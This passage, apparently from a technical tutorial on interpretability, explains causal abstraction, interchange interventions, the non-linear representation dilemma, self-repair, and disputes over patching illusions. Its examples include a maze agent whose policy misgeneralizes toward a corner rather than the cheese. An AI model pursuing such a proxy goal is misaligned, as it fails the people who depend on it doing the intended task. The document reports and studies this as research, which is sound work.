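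In mazes with the cheese in the training region, these signals were almost always correct. When the mouse was at the decision square and channel 73 was high, the cheese lay to the right in 98 percent of cases, and the mouse went right. With the cheese outside the training region, the mouse still went right in 98 percent of cases, but right led to the cheese in only 33 percent and to the corner in 65 percent. So the final layers respond to the signal the same way in both kinds of maze, but outside the training region the signal more often points to the corner than to the cheese. The researcher warned that decision squares are closer to the cheese and the corner in the training-like mazes and that he hadn't controlled for this.

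He then set channel 121 to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, where going up is usually a mistake. The mouse found the cheese in 52 percent of these mazes, compared with 40 percent for the unedited network. Zero is a realistic value because the channel is often near zero in ordinary runs. As in the Sokoban corridor levels, the improvement makes the edit's effect harder to dismiss as damage. But weakening any signal to go up should help in mazes chosen this way, so the result confirms what channel 121 does without showing that the misgeneralization originates there. That would also require testing the same edit in mazes where the cheese does lie upward, to see how much it hurts performance.

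The signal in channel 121 also pointed to the cheese less often the farther the cheese was from the top-right corner. The same distance stood out in the behavioral regression, and here it is related to an activation computed just before the network chooses its action. Neither study traced how the cheese's position in the middle layers becomes a direction in the last layer, or how the route to the corner replaces that direction when the cheese is far from the corner.

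## Causal abstraction as a common theory of both

The experiments on the maze network led to explanations in human terms, such as "the cheese's position helps to decide the turn". Causal abstraction theory defines when such an explanation is true of a network. It treats the explanation as a small causal model and requires that model to predict correctly what the network does, both in ordinary runs and under interventions. Changing the agent's surroundings and changing its activations are then two ways of testing the same requirement.

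### Two models and a translation

The theory compares a low-level model, here the network with every activation as a variable, with a high-level model that has a few variables a person can name. Suppose the high-level model of an agent in a T-maze has the agent register the side the cheese is on ($Z$) and turn to that side ($T$):

$$Z = C, \qquad T = Z .$$

An alignment map connects the two models by assigning each high-level variable a separate group of activations. It may leave out activations that have no counterpart in the high-level model. For each group, a rule converts the activations into a value of the variable, for example "if this channel is positive, $Z$ is right". Together, the rules translate a complete state of the network into a complete state of the high-level model, a translation that Geiger and colleagues call $\tau$. The map also defines a translation of interventions,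 called $\omega$, in which fixing a group's activations corresponds to fixing its variable at the value the rule gives for them.

The high-level model $H$ is a causal abstraction of the network $L$ if, for every intervention $i$ on the network that has a translation,

$$\tau(\text{state of } L \text{ under } i) = \text{state of } H \text{ under } \omega(i).$$

An experimenter can intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, or she can translate the intervention and run the high-level model. Both procedures have to end in the same high-level state.

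```
intervention on network  ---- run ---->  state of network
          |                                     |
      translate                             translate
          v                                     v
intervention on model    ---- run ---->  state of model
```

Geiger and colleagues trace this condition to Rubenstein and colleagues, who in 2017 called it an exact transformation between causal models. In 2019, Beckers and Halpern showed that some exact transformations do not give each high-level variable its own cluster of low-level variables, and they defined a stricter relation, constructive abstraction, that does. Others have used the theory to analyze weather patterns and human brains. Geiger and colleagues extended it to interventions that change how a variable is computed instead of fixing its value, because networks often spread one concept over many activations that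 also represent other concepts.

An alignment map simplifies a network in three ways. It drops variables, merges several variables into one, and merges values of a variable that it treats as equivalent. Geiger and colleagues illustrate the steps with a small network that outputs the larger of two positive numbers:

$$y_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad y_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad y_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \quad \text{output} = \tfrac12 (y_1 + y_2 + y_3).$$

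Dropping $y_3$, merging $y_1$ with $y_2$, and recording only which of the two is positive leaves a simple account in which the network finds the larger number and then outputs it. This account gives the correct output for every input. Geiger and colleagues present it as an abstraction of the network, but it fails under an intervention on the middle step. With the input (3, 5), the network computes $y_1 = 0$, $y_2 = 2$ and $y_3 = 8$, and outputs 5. If we replace $y_1$ and $y_2$ with their values for the input (9, 1), which are 8 and 0, the account predicts that the network will treat the first number as larger and output 3. Instead, the network outputs $\tfrac12(8 + 0 + 8) = 8$, which is neither number. The prediction fails because the account keeps only the sign of the difference, while the activations also carry its size. Merging values is safe only if the rest of the network responds to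 all of them in the same way.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

The replacement in the last example was an interchange intervention. The experimenter patches activations from a source run into a base run. She also makes the matching change in the high-level model, by giving the high-level variable the value it has on the source input. Then she compares the two outputs. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps on which they agree:

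$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{(b,s)} \mathbf{1}\big[\, T_L(b;\ h_S \leftarrow h_S(s)) = T_H(b;\ Z \leftarrow Z(s)) \,\big].$$

Here $b$ is the base input, $s$ the source input, $N$ the number of pairs, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the outputs agree and 0 otherwise. If each base input is paired only with itself, the swaps change nothing, and IIA is the high-level model's accuracy in predicting the network's ordinary outputs.

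Swapping also means the experimenter doesn't have to write the translation rules for the middle of the network by hand. The rule for a group translates its activations on an input into the value that the high-level variable has on that input. If two inputs produce the same activations but different values of the variable, no rule exists, and the high-level model is not an abstraction under that alignment. Activations that no input produces have no translation, so the edit that set channel 55 of the maze network to +5.5 is outside the scope of IIA.

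Testing every swap is rarely possible. One of Geiger and colleagues' examples is a task with four objects, each in one of three shapes. Even this task has 81 inputs, 6,561 pairs of base and source, and 531,441 combinations of a base with two sources. Researchers usually test only a sample of swaps, so the score depends on which swaps are in it.

### What each kind of experiment tests

In this theory, a behavioral experiment tests a chain of two variables, input → output. Any pattern of behavior fits such a chain, since the chain is only a table of what the agent does on each input. Geiger and colleagues discuss the consequence for LIME, which explains a network's output by fitting a simple model to the network's outputs on similar inputs. LIME gives the same explanation for any two networks that behave identically, which its designers consider an advantage. Even if the simple model is a decision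 tree with several steps, a good fit is no evidence that the network goes through those steps.

Patching tests whether the input affects the output only through a site $Z$, as in the chain input → $Z$ → output, with no arrow directly from input to output. Suppose the input changes from $x$ to $x'$. The total effect is the resulting change in the output. The indirect effect through $Z$ is the part of this change that disappears when the experimenter runs $x'$ with $Z$'s activations taken from $x$. If the two effects are equal, $Z$ completely mediates the change. In a network without memory or skip connections, a whole layer always passes this test because the input's whole effect on the output has to go through it, so the claim is informative only for a smaller group of activations.

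Ablation fits a third arrangement, in which the output depends on the input and on a switch that indicates whether the site is intact. This high-level model has no variable for the concept the site supposedly carries, so ablation can show that the network uses the site, but not how.

Causal scrubbing, the method used to swap the cheese channels, uses the high-level model only to decide which source inputs should be interchangeable. It never intervenes on that model, so it does not measure IIA. Measuring IIA for the maze network would require comparing the turn it makes after each swap with the turn the unedited network makes when someone actually moves the cheese.

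### Two networks that no input can tell apart

A constructed example shows what the middle variable adds. An agent sees which side the cheese is on ($C$, 0 for left and 1 for right) and the color of the walls ($W$, 0 for gray and 1 for brown), then turns left (0) or right (1). Two networks, each with two activations, control such agents. The symbol $\oplus$ is XOR, which is 1 if two bits differ and 0 otherwise.

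$$\text{Network 1:}\quad h_1 = C, \quad h_2 = W, \quad T = h_1$$
$$\text{Network 2:}\quad h_1 = C \oplus W, \quad h_2 = W, \quad T = h_1 \oplus h_2$$

Applying XOR twice with the same bit restores the original value, so network 2 also outputs $C$. Both networks turn toward the cheese on all four possible inputs, so no input intervention can distinguish them.

Now test the account that $h_1$ holds the cheese's side. If the experimenter copies $h_1$ from a source run with inputs $C'$ and $W'$, the turn should become $C'$. The four possible bases and four possible sources make 16 pairs. In network 1, the turn is $C'$ every time, so the account matches on 16 of 16. In network 2, the turn is $C' \oplus W' \oplus W$, which equals $C'$ only if the two runs have the same wall color. The account matches on 8 of 16. The pairs fall into four groups of four:

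| The source differs from the base in | Account | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | same turn | same turn | same turn |
| cheese side | turn reverses | turn reverses | turn reverses |
| wall color | same turn | same turn | turn reverses |
| both | turn reverses | turn reverses | same turn |

An experimenter who uses only sources that differ from the base only in the cheese's side would see just the first two rows and conclude that $h_1$ holds the cheese's side in both networks. To tell the networks apart, she has to choose sources that also differ in things that don't matter according to the account.

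An IIA score of 8 out of 16 has no clear meaning without a baseline, such as the score for an irrelevant site. Swapping $h_2$ in network 1 never changes the turn, but it also scores 8 out of 16, because the base and source have the cheese on the same side in half the pairs. With two equally common actions, a site with no effect scores 50 percent, and so can a site that strongly affects the action but not in the way the account predicts.

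The failure in network 2 also isn't caused by unusual activations. All four combinations of $h_1$ and $h_2$ occur on ordinary inputs, so every swap leaves the layer in a state that some real maze produces.

### Recoding the activations

Network 2 does contain the cheese's side, but in the relation between two activations. Define new coordinates

$$g_1 = h_1 \oplus h_2, \qquad g_2 = h_2 .$$

This recoding loses no information, because $h_1 = g_1 \oplus g_2$ recovers the original. In network 2, $g_1$ equals $C$ and $g_2$ equals $W$. The experimenter can recode the layer in both runs, take $g_1$ from the source and $g_2$ from the base, convert back, and let the run continue. The layer then holds $h_1 = C' \oplus W$ and $h_2 = W$, so the network outputs $C'$. The account "$g_1$ is the cheese's side" matches in all 16 cases.

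In terms of the original activations, this swap sets $h_1$ to whatever value makes $h_1 \oplus h_2$ equal to the source's cheese side. That value depends on $h_2$ in the base run, so it isn't a fixed number. Geiger and colleagues added this broader kind of intervention to the theory.

In real networks, researchers have to search for a recoding. Distributed alignment search trains a rotation of a layer's activations so that swaps in the rotated coordinates match the high-level model as often as possible. A rotation is enough for network 2 if the network computes the XOR as $|h_1 - h_2|$, which takes only two ReLUs. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees then makes one coordinate $(h_1 - h_2)/\sqrt{2}$, and the output depends only on that coordinate. Swapping it gives $C'$ in all 16 pairs.

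Recoding can also make an account fit a network that seems to work differently. A roundabout procedure first computes whether cheese side and wall color differ ($Z = C \oplus W$) and then combines $Z$ with the wall color ($T = Z \oplus W$). Network 1 doesn't do this literally, as network 2 does, but under the recoding $(h_1 \oplus h_2,\ h_2)$ its first coordinate is $C \oplus W$, and swapping that coordinate gives the turn that the roundabout procedure predicts in every pair. The table shows how many of the 16 swaps of $Z$ each procedure can match in each network, depending on which recodings the experimenter allows.

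| Allowed recodings | Network 1, direct | Network 1, roundabout | Network 2, direct | Network 2, roundabout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Rotations | 16 | fewer than 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Any reversible recoding | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

The entry "fewer than 16" is based on the assumption that network 1 turns right when $h_1$ exceeds one half. After a swap in rotated coordinates, $h_1$ is a weighted sum of bits from the two runs, and comparing a weighted sum with a threshold can't compute an XOR.

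### Why an unrestricted map can match anything

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the result in the last row of the table holds more generally. Under five assumptions, if an alignment map may use any reversible recoding of each layer, every algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it. Like IIA, their theorem concerns swaps of values that arise from actual inputs.

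A second constructed case shows how a recoding can achieve this. Suppose that network 1's activations can be any real numbers and that it turns right if $h_1$ exceeds one half. The proposed algorithm stores the cheese's side twice, as $Z_1 = C$ and $Z_2 = C$, and turns right only if both copies are "right", a check that network 1 does not make. In ordinary runs the copies agree and the algorithm turns toward the cheese. If a swap changes just one copy, the two may disagree, and the algorithm then turns left.

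Suppose the experimenter recodes the layer as two numbers, $C + 0.1W$ for the first copy and $C$ for the second. The four inputs give four different pairs, (0, 0), (0.1, 0), (1, 1) and (1.1, 1), so the recoding can be reversed on them. Swapping one number between runs can also create four pairs that no input produces, such as (1, 0). To convert these back, the experimenter must assign each one an activation state, and she may choose any that is unused. She chooses four different states in which $h_1$ is below one half, so the network turns left. The network now agrees with the double-checking algorithm on every swap. But the recoding supplies the rule for what happens when the copies disagree, and the network supplies only the last step, from $h_1$ to a turn.

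The five assumptions make room for this kind of construction in general.

1. The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text and for images made of pixels with finitely many values. Most real-valued activation states are then unused.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so a recoding can read any variable of the algorithm off the layer. If a layer had discarded the wall color, no recoding could recover it there.
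3. At every layer, some activation state produces each possible output, so the recoding has somewhere to send the combinations that swaps create.
4. The network is large enough, and its layers are in a suitable order, for the algorithm's steps to fit.
5. The network solves the task, so that it and the algorithm agree on ordinary inputs.

Sutter and colleagues show that, ignoring rounding error, the second assumption almost certainly holds for transformers with random weights. The third can fail in theory for language models with large vocabularies, although it seems to hold in practice. They describe the perfect map as extreme overfitting, because it uses complete information about the activations and the rest of the network.

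They call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. An experimenter who allows only linear maps assumes that the network stores information linearly, which may be wrong. For instance, Csordás and colleagues found in 2024 that small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences store symbols non-linearly. But if the experimenter allows any map, the test can no longer fail, so passing it is no evidence for the algorithm.

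### What learned maps do in experiments

The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tested whether training can find one. They first trained a small three-layer network to decide whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. Once the network was more than 99 percent accurate, they looked for several algorithms inside it, using single neurons, linear maps, or reversible neural networks as the recoding.

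For two algorithms that compute whether a pair matches, linear maps had high IIA in the earlier layers but substantially lower IIA in the third, while non-linear maps had nearly perfect IIA at every layer. So a finding that the network "holds this variable in its early layers" can depend on the choice of map. Even in a network with random weights, the most complex map reached an IIA above 80 percent. A third algorithm, which copies the first object and does everything else in one step, stayed at about 50 percent with all three kinds of map. Sutter and colleagues think their reversible network was too small to learn this one, because the first object seems to be recoverable from the activations.

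The second task used language models. After a sentence such as "Ann and Ben found a key, and Ben gave it to", the model should continue with "Ann". The proposed algorithm has a single middle variable, which records whether the names come in the order A, B, A or A, B, B. The researchers tested models from the Pythia family with 31 to 410 million parameters, and only the two largest had learned the task. The non-linear maps nevertheless aligned the algorithm with models of every size, and the alignment was perfect for models with random weights.

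The largest model began to perform the task at around training step 3,000. An eight-layer reversible network gave an IIA close to 100 percent at every stage of training, even before the model could do the task. Linear maps came close to that only toward the end, roughly as the model's own accuracy rose. The high IIA early in training can't show that the algorithm explains how the model solves the task, because the model didn't yet solve it. The researchers trained the map to make swaps produce the algorithm's answers, so the map itself must have learned much of the task. These results also go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

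Linear maps follow the model's performance, which suggests that they are a better guide to what the model does. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say that they can't justify it formally. They also note that linear maps sometimes had an IIA above the model's own accuracy, so these maps may learn part of the task too. An experimenter can estimate how much of a score comes from the map by training the same kind of map on a copy of the network with random weights. An IIA of 95 percent is weak evidence if the untrained copy reaches 90 percent.

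One experiment did show the map failing to generalize. IIA was low when the test sentences contained only names that had not appeared in the map's training data, although the maps had worked well on new sentences with familiar names.

### Whether a perfect match explains anything

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) connect the theorem to an old argument in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if a system implements a computation whenever some mapping exists between their states, then nearly every physical system implements nearly every computation. David Chalmers replied that the system's parts must also have causal relations that mirror those in the computation. Sutter and colleagues' maps satisfy a causal requirement of this kind, so their result is a stronger version of the old argument.

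Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the conclusion. They define implementation relative to a class of allowed recodings, and they count a match under any class as an implementation, even if the class is unrestricted. Their reason is that a match gives perfect control in principle, because someone who knows the recoding can change one variable of the algorithm without changing the others and correctly predict what the network will do.

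They say that not every implementation is a good explanation. Researchers usually see a small sample of an agent's behavior and want to know what it will do in other situations, after further training, or on a task whose limits nobody has specified. Suppose a child can tell whether two shapes are related in the same way as two faces. If she does this by comparing the pictures within each pair and then comparing the results, she should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. If she fails, that account of her method was wrong, or it was true only of faces.

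The constructed networks show why this standard excludes some accounts that a swap test accepts. The recoding behind the double-checking algorithm assigned codes to four particular inputs, so if someone paints the walls green, it has no code for the new input and the account makes no prediction. The direct account predicts that $h_1$ will still hold the cheese's side, which an experimenter can check. The failure on unfamiliar names in Sutter and colleagues' experiment is the same kind of evidence. Geiger, Harding and Icard also cite 2025 work by Huang and colleagues, who located variables in language models with linear maps and used them to predict how the models would handle variants of a task. In one task, the model must decide whether a price lies between two numbers, and a variant might change the currency.

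Part of Geiger, Harding and Icard's reply is weaker. They write that Sutter and colleagues found the required maps strikingly hard to identify and could not learn them even with multi-layered reversible networks. This is true for the algorithm that copies the first object, but the maps for the other algorithms were close to perfect. The difficulty of finding a map therefore does little to rule out spurious accounts, and their argument depends on generalization.

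Generalization is a matter of degree, though, and the test inputs have to differ enough from the training inputs to be informative. Sutter and colleagues' maps did generalize to new sentences made from familiar names, so the usual check in machine learning, a held-out set drawn from the same source as the training set, would not have revealed the problem.

### More than one correct account

Even when researchers allow only simple maps, a network can have more than one correct account. Sutter and colleagues cite Méloux and colleagues, who showed in 2025 that many algorithms can be aligned with the same network. Network 2 is a small example. With rotations allowed, the direct and the roundabout procedures both match it perfectly on every maze in the example.

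Several causal models can be true of the same network without conflict when each simplifies the next. One might link input directly to output, another might add a variable between them, and a third might include every activation. A behavioral account and a mechanistic account of the same agent often differ only in their level of detail.

The two procedures for network 2 are different, because neither simplifies the other. The direct account has a variable for the cheese's side in the middle of the network, while the roundabout account has one variable there for the wall color and another for whether wall color and cheese side differ. The accounts therefore imply different answers to whether the network represents the cheese's side. But their experimental predictions don't conflict, because one account covers swaps along the rotated coordinate and the other covers swaps of $h_1$, and both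 sets of predictions are correct.

The claim that "the network computes the cheese's side and turns toward it" is incomplete if it doesn't also specify which activations or directions hold the variable for the cheese's side and which swaps confirmed this. Researchers who find one good account can't conclude that the alternatives are false unless they have tested them with the same class of maps.

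### What the theory settles and what it leaves to judgment

Whether a high-level model is an abstraction of a network is a question of fact once an experimenter has fixed the model, an alignment map, and a set of inputs. A claim of exact abstraction is refuted by a single swap whose output differs from the model's prediction, as in the example of the network that outputs the larger of two numbers.

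Causal abstraction provides a test for candidate variables but doesn't generate them, so an experimenter may never test the right one. Geiger and colleagues use an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird has learned to peck at anything red. If the bird pecks at a crimson target, it is misleading to say that it pecked because the target was crimson, since it would have pecked at scarlet too. Likewise, an experimenter can't use swaps between ordinary mazes to distinguish a variable for the cheese's position from one for the position of any yellow patch.

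The choice of inputs affects the result as much as the choice of variables, as the restricted sources for network 2 showed. How the results are combined also matters. IIA is an average, so if an agent behaves differently in one maze in a thousand, an account that misses this can still score 99.9 percent. Beckers and colleagues proposed measuring an approximate abstraction by its largest error. This measure suits cases where rare failures are dangerous, but it is hard to estimate from a sample. Geiger and colleagues leave the measure open, on the grounds that some uses need an account that is perfectly accurate on certain inputs and others don't.

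Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case which maps to allow. Linear maps are reasonable when an experimenter has reason to think that the network stores the feature linearly. Otherwise, she has to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. Researchers faced the same trade-off with probes and proposed several remedies, such as measuring how much a probe can memorize, but never agreed on one.

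## Why the two kinds of experiment disagree, and how to check

If only one site in an agent's network holds the position of the cheese, moving the cheese should change the agent's action in the same way as editing that site to match. Often the two have different effects. The agent may follow the cheese but hardly respond to the edit, or the edit may have effects that no change to the surroundings produces through that site. These mismatches have different causes, so knowing which one has occurred rules out many explanations.

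### The input changes the behavior and the edit doesn't

One cause is that other parts of the network carry the same information as the edited part. This is probably part of why real cheese directed the mouse in the maze network better than edits to the eleven cheese channels did. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) found a more extreme case in the language model GPT-2, in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, part of a dispute described below. GPT-2 can do the two-name task from the previous section, such as naming Mary as the recipient when Mary and John visit a store and John then gives someone milk. To do this, it uses a variable for whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause.

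Wu and colleagues looked for this variable with distributed alignment search, training one direction at a time and scoring it by interchange intervention accuracy. A direction in the output of layer 8 (counting from zero) scored about 70 percent. This layer contains attention heads, which copy information from one word's position to another's. Every direction trained within a single head scored 0 percent, and a direction spanning the two most important heads scored less than 20 percent.

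An analyst who edited one head at a time would have concluded that none mattered. Testing sites in pairs soon requires many experiments, since 128 channels form 8,128 pairs. Wu and colleagues instead edited all the heads together, leaving out one at a time, and noted which omissions reduced accuracy the most.

### Later layers make up for the loss

Another cause is the backup parts described earlier, which take over when an experimenter disables the original part. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training and so encourages backups to form.

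Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the compensation for single attention heads. A transformer adds the output of every part to a running total, the residual stream, and computes the scores for the next word from this total. The direct effect of a head is what its own output adds to the score of the correct word. Self-repair is the difference between the change in the score and the change in the direct effect:

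$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{score} - \Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the score. Replacing the head's output with its output on unrelated text reduces this direct effect to about zero. If the score falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

Rushing and Nanda removed attention heads one at a time from several families of models. On ordinary text of the kind the models were trained on, they found self-repair for many heads in later layers. The repair was usually incomplete and varied widely from word to word. Sometimes it more than made up for the missing head, so the model predicted better without it.

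Part of the compensation doesn't involve any reaction by later heads or neurons. Before computing the scores, the model divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ that grows with the stream's size, a step known as LayerNorm. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the new factor $S'$ is smaller and everything that remains counts for more:

$$\Delta\text{score} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{score} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

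If the score was 15, the head's direct effect was 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02, then the score changes by $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$. The 2 percent change in scale offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this mechanism offsets about 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average, but they caution that the figure shows only that the mechanism matters, not precisely how much.

Later neurons can also partly cancel an earlier contribution. If a head adds $x$ to a score and a later neuron subtracts $0.7x$ in response, removing the head removes both contributions, and the score falls by only $0.3x$. A few neurons often account for much of this cancellation. In over 40 percent of the cases examined in the language model Llama-7B, a single one of the last layer's 11,008 neurons made up for at least 10 percent of one head's direct effect. Which neuron did so varied from text to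 text, so an analyst can't identify the compensating neurons once and disable them for every text.

To check whether later layers are compensating, an experimenter can ablate the site again while holding all later parts fixed at their values from the base run. If the behavior now changes, the site contributed and later parts had been compensating for its loss. If it still doesn't change, either another site carries the information in parallel or this site doesn't matter. Rushing and Nanda think self-repair interferes less with finding the important parts than with measuring how important they are, because a few parts matter far more than the rest. They advise against ablating with zeros because it disturbs the scale of the residual stream most.

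An agent can also undo a one-step edit by turning around at the next step, so the experimenter should compare action scores at the edited step.

### The site is no longer in use

An edit can also miss a word's influence because the information has moved. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) studied how a small language model judges the movie review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it." They replaced the model's activations at "cherished" with those from a run on a negative review. At layer 2, this moved the judgment about half as far as replacing the whole review did, but at layer 10, only about a tenth as far, because the network had already passed most of the information on to the last word. An experimenter who edited "cherished" only at layer 10 would greatly underestimate its influence. Patching the same position at every layer shows where the information is at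 each stage.

### The edit changes the behavior and no input does so through that site

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain the opposite mismatch with a network of three hidden units that takes a number $x$ and returns it:

$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x.$$

Unit $h_1$ copies the input but has no effect on the output. Unit $h_2$ would affect the output, but it is zero for every input, so it is a dormant pathway. Only $h_3$ carries the input to the output.

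An experimenter can patch along a direction $v$ of length 1, replacing only the part of the activations that lies along it:

$$h^{\text{patched}} = h^{\text{base}} + \left(v \cdot h^{\text{source}} - v \cdot h^{\text{base}}\right) v.$$

Let the base input be 1, the source input 5, and $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which mixes the first two units. Then $v \cdot h$ is $1/\sqrt2$ in the base run and $5/\sqrt2$ in the source run. The intervention multiplies the difference, $4/\sqrt2$, by $v$ and adds the result, $(2, 2, 0)$, to the base activations.

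| Run | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Source, input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Patch $h_3$ | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Patch $h_1$ | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Patch $h_2$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Patch $h_1$ and $h_2$ entirely | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Patch along $v$ | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The patch along $v$ makes the network output 5, as if the input had been 5, although $h_3$ is still 1. The patch reads the difference between the inputs from $h_1$, which the network never uses, and writes half of it into $h_2$, which no input ever activates. If the experimenter's site consists of $h_1$ and $h_2$, patching along $v$ has the full effect, but copying the whole site has none.

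### A learned direction in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small on the task with Mary and John. They trained a direction in the MLP of layer 8, the part of the layer that processes each word's position separately. Earlier work had found that this MLP contributes very little to the choice of name. The MLP computes 3,072 activations and then compresses them into 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the directions in it can't affect anything later.

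They measured how much of the model's preference for the correct name a patch removed. At 100 percent no preference is left, and above that the model prefers the wrong name. They also counted how often the model's answer changed to the wrong name. For comparison, they trained a direction in the residual stream after layer 8.

| What they patched | MLP: preference removed | MLP: answers changed | Residual stream: preference removed | Residual stream: answers changed |
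|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same without its ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Everything at the site | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The minus sign means that copying the whole MLP slightly increased the model's confidence in the correct name. The learned direction in the MLP therefore gets most of its effect from a part that does not itself affect later layers, as $v$ does in the three-unit network. The direction in the residual stream keeps nearly all of its effect without the part that has almost no effect on the heads that determine the name.

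Overfitting doesn't explain the result, because Makelov and colleagues tested on sentences with new names, objects and wording. They also replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and found a direction with an even stronger effect. They expect such directions in any MLP that lies between two parts of a network that exchange information through the residual stream.

### Whether such effects are illusions

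Makelov and colleagues call the MLP result an interpretability illusion, a term Wu and colleagues reject. Wu and colleagues first argue that good directions also fail the test for an illusion, which removes the part of a direction that doesn't affect the output and checks whether the effect remains. In the three-unit network, the direction of $h_3$ is $(0, 0, 1)$, the sum of $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$, which doesn't affect the output, and $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, which does. Patching along the full direction moves the output from 1 to 5, but patching with the second part alone moves it only to 1.8, so this genuine direction keeps just 20 percent of its effect.

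This figure depends on leaving the second part at its reduced length. The patching formula assumes a vector of length 1, and if the experimenter rescales $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$ to that length, the output is 5 and the full effect remains. But the misleading direction $v$ also keeps its full effect after rescaling, because the output depends on only one direction in this layer. Without rescaling, $v$ keeps 40 percent and so looks better than $h_3$. The three-unit network is therefore too small for the test to work with or without rescaling. In GPT-2 the test separates the two learned directions, as the table shows.

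Wu and colleagues also object to the measure because an intervention that lowers the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of the preference but has no noticeable effect. They treat an accuracy of 4.2 percent as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued in their original paper that several parts of a network often contribute to one signal, so three parts with effects of this size would together change the answer. GPT-2's preference on these sentences was also far from borderline, averaging about 33 to 1. Removing 46.7 percent of it on the logarithmic scale leaves roughly 6.5 to 1, which is a substantial shift, although the model still gives the correct name.

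In another experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained directions to make a language model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, training and testing each one on the same pair of facts. Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection here. They point out that such a direction only has to produce one fixed answer, so its success is weak evidence about how the model stores facts.

The deeper disagreement is about what counts as part of the network's computation. Wu and colleagues describe the three-unit network as computing $x - x + x$, which copies the input in two ways. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction is artificial in this network, since rotating the hidden layer makes $v$ the direction that carries the signal. They say that in a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix MLP activations with residual stream activations. Wu and colleagues would regard well-supported cases in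 real models as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion."

Both readings fit the GPT-2 result, but they support different claims. The patch shows that a change within the MLP can shift the model's choice, which matters to anyone who wants to steer the model. It doesn't show that the MLP passes information about which name came first to the rest of the network, and the whole-MLP patch is good evidence that it doesn't on these sentences. But a pathway that is dormant on every input tested so far might become active when an agent enters an unfamiliar environment, so an analyst interested in safety has reason to record it.

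### Edits outside the natural range

The value 2 in $h_2$ lies outside the natural range, the set of activations that the network produces on ordinary inputs. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) studied how common such departures are in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. Suppose the natural values of two activations fill a disk of radius $r$. Measured from the center, one input gives $(r, 0)$ and another gives $(0, r)$. Copying the first coordinate from the first input into the second gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the disk because it is $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from the center. Grant and colleagues prove that patching single coordinates eventually leaves the natural range for every shape except a box whose sides line up with the coordinates.

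They then measured the departures for three methods used on language models: adding an average difference in activations between groups of inputs, substituting the reconstructions of a sparse autoencoder, and a form of distributed alignment search. They compared the natural and edited activations with the earth mover's distance, which measures how far the points of one cloud must move to turn it into the other. For all three methods, this distance was larger than when natural activations were compared with each other.

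A departure can be harmless, so Grant and colleagues don't conclude that these methods give wrong answers. If the next layer multiplies the activations by a matrix $W$ and the change $\delta$ satisfies $W\delta = 0$, the layer's output stays the same. Similarly, if the rest of the network responds only to whether a channel is positive, raising it from 0.6 to 5.5 doesn't affect the action. That increase can still invalidate a claim about a layer in between, whose values may change even though the action doesn't.

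A departure is harmful, or "pernicious" in their terms, if it activates pathways that ordinary inputs don't use. The edit can then produce the expected behavior for the wrong reason. It can also cause changes that the test doesn't reveal. For example, an edit could turn a mouse toward the chosen corridor but make it walk into walls in untested mazes. Whether a departure is harmful therefore depends on the claim the experimenter wants to support.

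Grant and colleagues add a term, the Counterfactual Latent loss, to the training of an alignment map to keep the edited activations close to natural ones. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, this reduced departures from natural activations without lowering the accuracy of the edits. A version that constrains only the directions meant to carry the variable made interventions work better on unfamiliar inputs in small artificial tasks. They present the method as a first step, and it reduces all departures without identifying the harmful ones.

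### Learned edits that do more than the whole site

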